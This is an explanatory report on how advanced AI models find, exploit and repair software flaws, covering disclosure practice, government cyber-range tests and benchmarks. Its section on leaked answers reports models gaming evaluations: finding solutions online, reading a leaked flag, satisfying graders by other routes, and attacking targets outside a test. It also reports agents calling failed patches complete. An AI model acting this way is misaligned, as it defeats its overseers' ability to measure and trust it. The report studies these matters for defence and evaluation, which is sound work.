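# Testing how advanced AI can attack and defend software, and sharing what is found

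## How are software flaws found and fixed, and where does AI come in?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading other people's records or taking over the machine. An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person weeks. AI systems can now find flaws, write exploits for them and patch the software, often with little human help. Attackers and defenders both want these abilities, so governments, AI developers, software companies and open-source projects have begun working together to test them. They also argue about who should get the strongest models first and how to share what the models find.

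### One website and the software under it

A hospital's website for booking appointments depends on several layers of software, known together as the software stack. The top layer is the application, which shows the free slots and stores the patient's choice. The application relies on libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs such as encrypting the connection or shrinking an uploaded photograph of a referral letter. Below the libraries are a database and an operating system, and at the bottom is firmware, the software built into the machine's components. The hospital's supplier wrote only the application, but a serious flaw in any layer can expose the patients' records.

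Many libraries are open source, which means that anyone may read the code and build it into a product. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the code and decide which changes go in. The standard example of the risks is Log4j, a free library that records what a program does. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, volunteers maintain Log4j, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. When a severe flaw in Log4j became public, every organisation that used one of those packages was at risk. No list of these packages existed, so organisations had to search their own systems for copies of Log4j, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

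### The life of a flaw

Suppose the library that shrinks the hospital's photographs has a flaw. In 2019 a volunteer adds support for an old picture format, and the new code relies on the size a file declares without checking it. The reviewer misses the mistake, the next release spreads it to the booking site and many other products, and nothing visibly goes wrong for seven years. Real flaws can go unreported for that long. The Log4j team accepted the feature that contained its flaw in July 2013, and an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw more than eight years later.

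In June 2026 a researcher notices that a malformed picture crashes the library. If an attacker had noticed first, they would have kept quiet and, with no patch available, could have used the flaw against any system running the library until someone else found it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known, though some writers use the term for any flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI and software flaws, cites an earlier measurement in which zero-day attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

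The researcher in this story instead writes privately to the maintainers and encloses the picture as proof. The maintainers then have to triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and urgent. On day 5 they reproduce the crash and conclude that an outsider could use it to take control of a server. They then request a CVE, a numbered entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The MITRE corporation has maintained the list since 1999 with US government sponsorship, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST. MITRE and authorised vendors and research groups around the world assign the numbers. They can reserve a number while details are missing, or reject a request. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describes the number's purpose as letting different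 parties be confident that they are talking about the same flaw.

By day 40 the maintainers have a patch. It has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, which is difficult. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. On day 45 the maintainers release a corrected version and publish an advisory with the CVE number.

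Attackers can learn about a flaw from the same advisory that alerts the hospital's supplier, and they may find clues even before it is published. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, regards a patch in public source code as usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches to work out what they repair. This may have happened with Log4j. The maintainers put their fix into the public code on December 5, 2021 and marked a trial version the next day. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit, one day before the official upgrade came out. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it a reasonable hypothesis that someone had discovered the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify it.

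The hospital is still exposed on day 45. Its supplier must test the booking software with the new version of the library, and ships an update on day 80. The hospital's technicians, who do not want to break the booking system on a weekday, install it on day 110. The patients' records therefore remain exposed for 65 days after the library is patched. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, wrote that flaws in phones and chips are fixed for users only when they download and install the update, and that waiting for one company to pass on another's patch lengthens the process. In large organisations, a patch for software on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues.

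Attackers do much of their work in this gap. Five days after the Log4j disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to a surge in new zero-days. They also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) reviewed in *Sovereign by necessity?* also relied on familiar weaknesses, including unpatched systems and default passwords. Developing a patch faster therefore helps the hospital only if the hospital also installs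 it faster, and finding more flaws doesn't speed up either step.

### Who does the work, and the ninety days

Large software companies, usually called vendors, have their own security teams. They also run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Mosk (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026) counted about 7,200 outside people and teams whom vendors credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. Most are independent individuals, and the public credit is part of their reward.

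An open-source project may have nobody whose job is to handle security flaws. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers write a security policy, form a team for handling flaws, set up a way to receive reports and a private place to develop patches, find a contact who can assign CVE numbers, and keep a list of people to warn early. A company can give this work to a department, but a volunteer has to spend evenings on it before writing the first patch.

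Coordinators step in when a reporter cannot reach a vendor, when the two are in dispute, or when one flaw affects many companies at once. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this since it opened in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Government agencies mostly work later in the process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to sponsor the CVE list and keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so that organisations can patch those first. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median wait was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, compared with the 65 days taken by the hospital in the story.

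Most of these people follow coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the software's maker first and the public later, usually once a patch exists. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do about what they know, and who else needs to know it and when. According to the guide, no formula for these decisions minimises harm. Warning the public without offering a remedy can help attackers, but staying silent leaves users unable to protect themselves.

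Embargoes usually last 90 days. Google Project Zero says it sets a deadline because its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the team's current rules, a report becomes public after 90 days if the vendor has not released a patch. If the vendor patches the flaw in time, the details stay private for another 30 days so that users can install the update. A vendor that is nearly ready can get a 14-day extension, and a flaw that attackers are already using gets a 7-day deadline. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the team's 2,131 reports.

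Publishing an unfixed flaw could endanger users. Project Zero responds that few of its reports reach the deadline unfixed, and that each report typically describes only one part of an attack. It argues that anyone able to build the rest could usually have found another way in. This is the team's judgement of its own policy, and it assumes that attackers need considerable skill and time to turn a report into an attack.

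The deadline was still in force in late 2026. On November 3, Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed an Apple flaw that had been reported on October 30 and had a deadline of January 28, 2027. The fastest fix for a flaw reported in 2026 came the same day, from the font library FreeType, and the slowest took a graphics chip company 101 days. Six reports were overdue, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

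An embargo makes sense only if the finder is probably the only one who knows about the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. CERT/CC is more cautious: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." The case for a long embargo weakens as more people and machines search the same code, and maintainers now disagree about how long embargoes should last.

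### From random input to AI agents

Programmers have long used software to look for flaws in other software. The most productive method has been fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or randomly altered input until something breaks. A modern fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps the inputs that reach new parts, so the search is not purely random. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had made 23,907 reports by 2021, and the projects fixed 71% of them within 90 days. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program, but without that understanding it can run for a very long time without finding a flaw that only an unusual combination of inputs will trigger.

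Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read code. In 2024 Project Zero and Google DeepMind built one into Big Sleep, an AI agent that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Google Project Zero (2024) describes the first real flaw the agent found. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes might have left behind. They chose SQLite because a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had found a flaw there earlier that year. The agent formed a theory, tried a test that failed for an unrelated reason, switched to another part of the program and found an input that crashed SQLite. The SQLite developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

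The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. But the fuzzer they used handles database commands poorly, and they thought one made specially for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the agent at finding flaws. They still believed the agent's discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

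In 2025, acting on a tip from Google's threat analysts, the AI agent Big Sleep found another flaw in SQLite that, according to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers had known about. By October 2026 the project had reported 87 flaws, and Lbath and colleagues list 82 of them as fixed. They also report that in early 2024 language models mostly carried out single steps in a process that people had designed, but by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in a given piece of real software without human intervention.

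Big Sleep was built for security research. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI developer Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a general-purpose model, and Mosk reports that Anthropic did not train it to find flaws. That ability emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working independently. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. In independent tests, it did this far better than the public models of the time.

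Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

### One skill, two uses

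A defender who wants to repair the hospital's image library and a thief who wants its patient records begin in the same way. Both read the code, guess where it might fail and build an input to test the guess. A working exploit is the best evidence a maintainer can get, and it is also what the thief needs. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the thief breaks in. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into finding a flaw, confirming it, patching it and checking the patch, and they class only patching as mainly defensive. The skill is called dual-use because it serves both attack and defence, so training a model to find flaws for defenders also makes it more useful to thieves.

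AI developers have responded partly by limiting access to their models' security capabilities. According to Mosk, the public versions of leading models restrict high-risk security work, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted versions to vetted professionals. Defensive access means giving vetted defenders a capable model earlier than the public, or with fewer restrictions. Its supporters hope for a head start, a period when defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, limit how long a head start can last, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release or choose who uses them. If many defenders search the same libraries during the head start, they will often find the same flaws. This has led to interest in a clearinghouse, a body that collects reports from many sources, checks and merges them,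 and passes them to people who can act on them.

Deciding whether a model needs such handling requires measuring what it can do. In red-teaming, testers attack systems with permission to learn how they fail, and they have AI models do the same under controlled conditions. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise with a checkable answer, often a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Both keep tests away from real systems, such as those in hospitals, but are less realistic. For instance, the simulated company network on which the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview had nobody defending it.

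## How good are current AI systems at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws?

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for them and take over a simulated company network without human help. They can also write patches that maintainers accept. But researchers have measured repair much less than attack, and many repairs failed in the most detailed comparison so far. The public evidence comes mainly from three kinds of test, which measure different things.

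### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag task is easy to score, because the model has to find a hidden string and its answer is either right or wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and reports the share of attempts that succeed. These tasks are shorter than a real attack, in which someone has to link dozens of steps across many machines. They are still a better guide to ability than a quiz. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several kinds of security test, found that a model's knowledge of the subject does not imply an ability to attack or defend.

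A cyber range adds those steps back. The model starts inside a simulated network, as if it had already broken in, and tries to reach a goal such as controlling every machine. Testers count the runs that reach the goal, or the average number of steps completed. This measures planning and persistence as well as skill. But a range's builders usually plant a route through it, and nobody watches the network for intruders.

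The third kind of test uses real flaws from the past. Researchers restore the old, vulnerable version of a program, give the model a description of the flaw and ask for an exploit. The code is real, but the model doesn't have to find the flaw, and information about it is already public. These benchmarks also use different definitions of success. CyberGym, which covers 1,507 flaws, mainly checks whether the model can make the program crash, according to a comparison of such tests in Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*. A crash shows that a flaw is real, but most attackers want to do more than crash a program.

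Scores for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws depend on the model, its budget and the software that gives it tools. On CyberGym in August 2026, a system built by the security company TrendAI scored 97.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A low score may therefore reflect a small budget or a poor set-up.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's results from spring 2026 are already out of date, but they shaped the debate. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

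Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

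Three successes in ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of how often the model can finish the range. If its chance of success is the same on every attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, three or more successes would occur in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. At 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. A model near the bottom of that interval would be a very different tool from one near the top.

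A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap this large on The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two companies' models as on a par, but ten attempts each are too few to distinguish equal ability from a fairly large gap.

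The small numbers matter less if the question is whether an AI system can carry out such an attack at all, because one complete run is enough to show that it can. An attacker who can keep trying also does not need a high success rate. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success.

A bigger limitation is that neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, reported that four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones by July. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

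AISI has since built harder ranges. It built the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

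*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at about 74%, so this result, unlike the one from April, establishes a high success rate under the test conditions.

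Those conditions still favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do. The public gets a more restricted system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would stop most casual attempts, but the model still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the test requests.

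AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion because it is one simulated network, not a sample of critical systems.

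Other companies' models have done less well on the new ranges, though AISI has not tested the newest of them in the same way. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the Doing Life range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither finished Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model whose parameters became public about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and when AISI published the Zero Energy results, it had not yet run the range on the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

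AISI's new ranges include real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got around these in some runs. A defender that notices an attack and reacts to it can be harder to beat. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, describes an automated defender that changed the network's rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate then fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company was promoting its own technology and the results vary widely, but they suggest that success against an undefended network poorly predicts success against a defended one.

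### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by measuring how long a task they can complete. It uses a set of self-contained hacking exercises and defines the length of each task as the time a human expert would need. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date to estimate how quickly this task length doubles.

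In November 2025 the estimated doubling time was 8 months, which means nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Readers have good reason not to rely on the exact figures. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer use the set to find the model's limit. AISI also capped each model at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, compared with 100 million in the ranges. Without the cap, models succeeded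 so often that AISI could not calculate a length.

The direction of the trend seems more certain than its speed. Leaving out any one model moved the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures software engineering in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

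Benchmarks built from past flaws reveal differences between models that perform similarly on a cyber range. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for each of 16 stages it completes toward a full exploit. At the top stage, an attacker can make the program run any code.

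Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seemed level on The Last Ones, but not on the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview reached the top stage on 21 of them and GPT-5.5 on 2, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026). A complete exploit by Mythos Preview typically cost about $220. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that the model averaged 9.90 stages out of 16, with occasional nudges to keep it working.

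CAISI's July test of Kimi K3 shows why it helps to report the stages a model reaches as well as the final outcome. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, earned 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the top stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail score would have given Kimi K3 zero and hidden its partial progress, but the percentage alone might suggest that it sometimes reached the top stage.

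ExploitBench was difficult for only a short time. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by the time OpenAI released it. The benchmark can still track weaker models, but it can't show how much better the next strong model is.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. It gives no partial credit, and a model passes only if it can run code of its choice. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120, or about 17% and 13%. Both figures understate the models' ability, because many of the flaws do not let an attacker run code of their choice. The benchmark's developers told the research group Epoch AI that 60–70% of them probably do. If the true share is 65%, the two models exploited about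 27% and 21% of the flaws that allow it. The gap between the models is much smaller than on ExploitBench. The tests differ in several ways. For example, ExploitGym turns off standard protections that ExploitBench leaves on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to make sense of such conflicting results. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the models equal because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several older benchmarks were so nearly solved that a better model could hardly score higher. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was real. The index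 is much weaker evidence about finding flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, and only one is explicitly about defence.

### When the answers leak

A further weakness of tests built from public flaws is that the answers are public too. A model's training data may include advisories, patches and sometimes complete exploits. A model that reproduces one of these will pass the test, but it may fail on a flaw that nobody has written about. Researchers call this training data contamination. It is hard to rule out because developers seldom publish their training data, and a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

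CAISI distinguishes this from two other ways a model can get a score it has not earned. In the first, the model finds the answer during the test. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records and discovered that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, with the help of solutions it found online. OpenAI's o3 had done so once. In another case, CAISI had accidentally left the secret string in a configuration file, and agents found it. Testing models only on flaws that became public after their training does not prevent this, because they can still look the flaws up.

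The other way is to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In CVE-Bench, a model has to use a particular flaw to produce a visible effect on a server, but the scoring program checks only for the effect, and several models produced it by other means. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were common. Every model it checked had tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, though no guess succeeded. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes agents going after targets outside the test.

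Testers can cut off internet access and read the records of each run, but neither step removes what a model has already memorised. The only sure way to rule out memorisation is to test the model on flaws that no one has published.

### Finding new flaws

Finding new flaws is good evidence of a model's ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI-testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Its successful runs also cost much less than the older model's, assuming the same price per token.

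Most of the flaws that the best systems report are real. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them. A security firm checked the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to the public, and confirmed 96%. In October 2026, 94.5% of one agent's reports about a company's code proved true. That agent was built on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. These percentages cover only what the systems reported, so a system that reported ten real flaws and missed a thousand would score 100%. Nobody knows how many flaws these systems missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program.

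It is also hard to tell how much better each new model is. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve. It instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

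Two examples support that reading. The security startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. In curl, a data-transfer library whose maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Its skill at writing exploits helps here, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

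### Can AI systems repair what they find?

A patch is harder to judge than an exploit because it has to stop every way of using the flaw and leave the rest of the program working, while an exploit only has to work once. Lbath and colleagues treat passing the available tests as necessary but not sufficient, and they call repair the least measured of the abilities they reviewed.

The limited evidence on AI repairs to real software is encouraging. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. On a benchmark of real flaws, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81–84%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that writes patches for partner organisations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. That rate may miss incomplete fixes, because a project usually withdraws a patch after someone notices that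 it has caused a problem. A patch that leaves a second way in may cause no problem until an attacker finds it.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested attack and repair on the same flaws, then attacked the repaired software again. To reduce the risk of leaked answers, the researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no published solution. Four contained flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a variant of a protocol that they had constructed. Attackers had to submit an exploit, and defenders a repair that kept the software working. Each agent had three hours and was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

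Ordinary programs, rather than an AI model, assigned these scores. The researchers wrote and reviewed the programs to match the aim of each task. Such a program always gives the same submission the same score, and a confident explanation from the agent does not affect the result. It can still miss something its author did not think of. The average scores across seven combinations of a model and its tools were as follows.

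| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in two. In C and D0, some systems could attack but none earned credit for repair. Two further environments tested weaknesses in cryptography with a mix of public and constructed challenges. Repair scores were higher in both, by 0.596 and 0.204.

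Heldt and colleagues also compared exploitation and repair on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, exploiting 161 and repairing 175. Its 6.7-percentage-point lead in repair could be due to chance, because an interval that accounts for many of the flaws coming from the same projects runs from −1.8 to +15.1 points. The other two systems did worse at repair by 11.0 and 22.5 points, differences too large to be explained by chance. The test for repairs was also lenient. A patch passed if the software could be built with it and the signs of the exploit disappeared, and the test did not try further attacks.

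In a separate analysis, the researchers looked at 524 intervals during the defenders' work when the software did not change, the original exploit had stopped working, and the researchers had tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these intervals (18%). This shows that software can pass a test with the original exploit and still be open to attack. The 18% isn't an estimate of how often finished AI patches fail, because some intervals captured unfinished work and many came from the same session.

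In a harsher experiment, an attacker and a defender took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch before responding, much as real attackers study published patches. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the defender's patch did not build or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues checked the patches in detail in only five rounds, so they cannot say how many of the 115 wins came from getting around a working patch.

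The agents also could not reliably judge their own repairs. In the nonpublic environments, nine of the 12 reviewed repairs that an agent had declared complete received less than full marks. One patch removed the security failure but broke something else, and it scored zero although the agent had reported that its own tests passed. Telling agents where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. Giving GPT-6 Sol structured instructions for reviewing its work, instead of a general request to do so, changed the result in only one of nine comparisons.

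The study's five environments are not a random sample, because the researchers chose software they knew well. They have withheld the code and the exploits to protect users, so others can recalculate the tables but can't freely repeat the tests. Although no solutions were published, a model's training data may still have included something relevant. The results are better evidence that repair can lag badly behind attack than of how often this happens.

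### Why one average cannot say who benefits

Attack leads repair by an average of 0.164 across the five nonpublic environments. This gap depends on which environments the researchers included, so it is not enough to conclude that AI favours attackers. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.067 over 15 matched pairs, but excluding environment A changed this to a 0.167 lead for attack.

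Results depend just as much on the kind of flaw. Of the 209 public flaws, 20 involved a program using memory it had already released. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 and repaired 11. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 23 and repaired 29 of 30 flaws in which a program writes outside its allotted memory. A company whose software has many flaws of the first kind faces more risk than the overall average suggests.

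The difference between a model's attack and repair scores also doesn't show how high either score is. In the nonpublic environments, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same repair score, 0.217. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.383 higher on attack than on repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.172 higher on repair than on attack, only because it was so poor at attacking. A defender choosing between them for repair work would gain nothing by picking Gemini because of its lead in repair over attack. The two scales also aren't equivalent, since half marks for an exploit don't represent the same level of achievement as half marks for a patch.

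Even perfectly comparable rates of exploitation and repair would not show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a program has ten flaws, an AI defender repairs each one with a probability of 90%, and an AI attacker can exploit each remaining flaw with a probability of 50%. Each flaw then has a 5% chance of being both unrepaired and exploitable. If the flaws are independent, the attacker has about a 40% chance of getting in through at least one of them, despite the defender's much higher success rate.

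Defenders have advantages too. A good patch protects everyone who installs it, and a defender who has the source code can search it for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet reach the program. How much these advantages help depends on how quickly people install patches and whether attackers or defenders get the capable model first, and benchmarks don't measure either.

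## How can governments, AI developers, companies and open-source projects test together?

For AI to make the hospital's booking site safer, somebody has to test the newest model, know what attackers are doing, have a realistic copy of the site, and get a repair accepted into the library the site uses. A model's score on one piece of software covers only part of this, and no single organisation can do it all. The fullest public attempt to do it jointly was a US government contest that ended in August 2025. Governments have since tested more AI models before release, but the US government has disclosed little about how it tests them.

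### What each party has

AI developers have models that nobody else can use yet. They can switch off a model's safeguards, and they keep the logs of what it did. Governments know more about what foreign intelligence services and criminal groups are attempting, and they can build classified tests that no model has been trained on. Companies such as the hospital's supplier have the production systems, with the exact versions, settings and connections that patients depend on. Open-source maintainers know what their code should do, and only they can put a fix into the official version.

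Each party also makes mistakes that another could correct. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers believed that other safeguards made two flaws in the company's AI agent useless to an attacker. US government researchers combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary error as a security flaw. For example, the Apache POI project, which makes a library for reading office documents, tells users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a file, so it doesn't count such an error as a security flaw when a testing tool triggers one.

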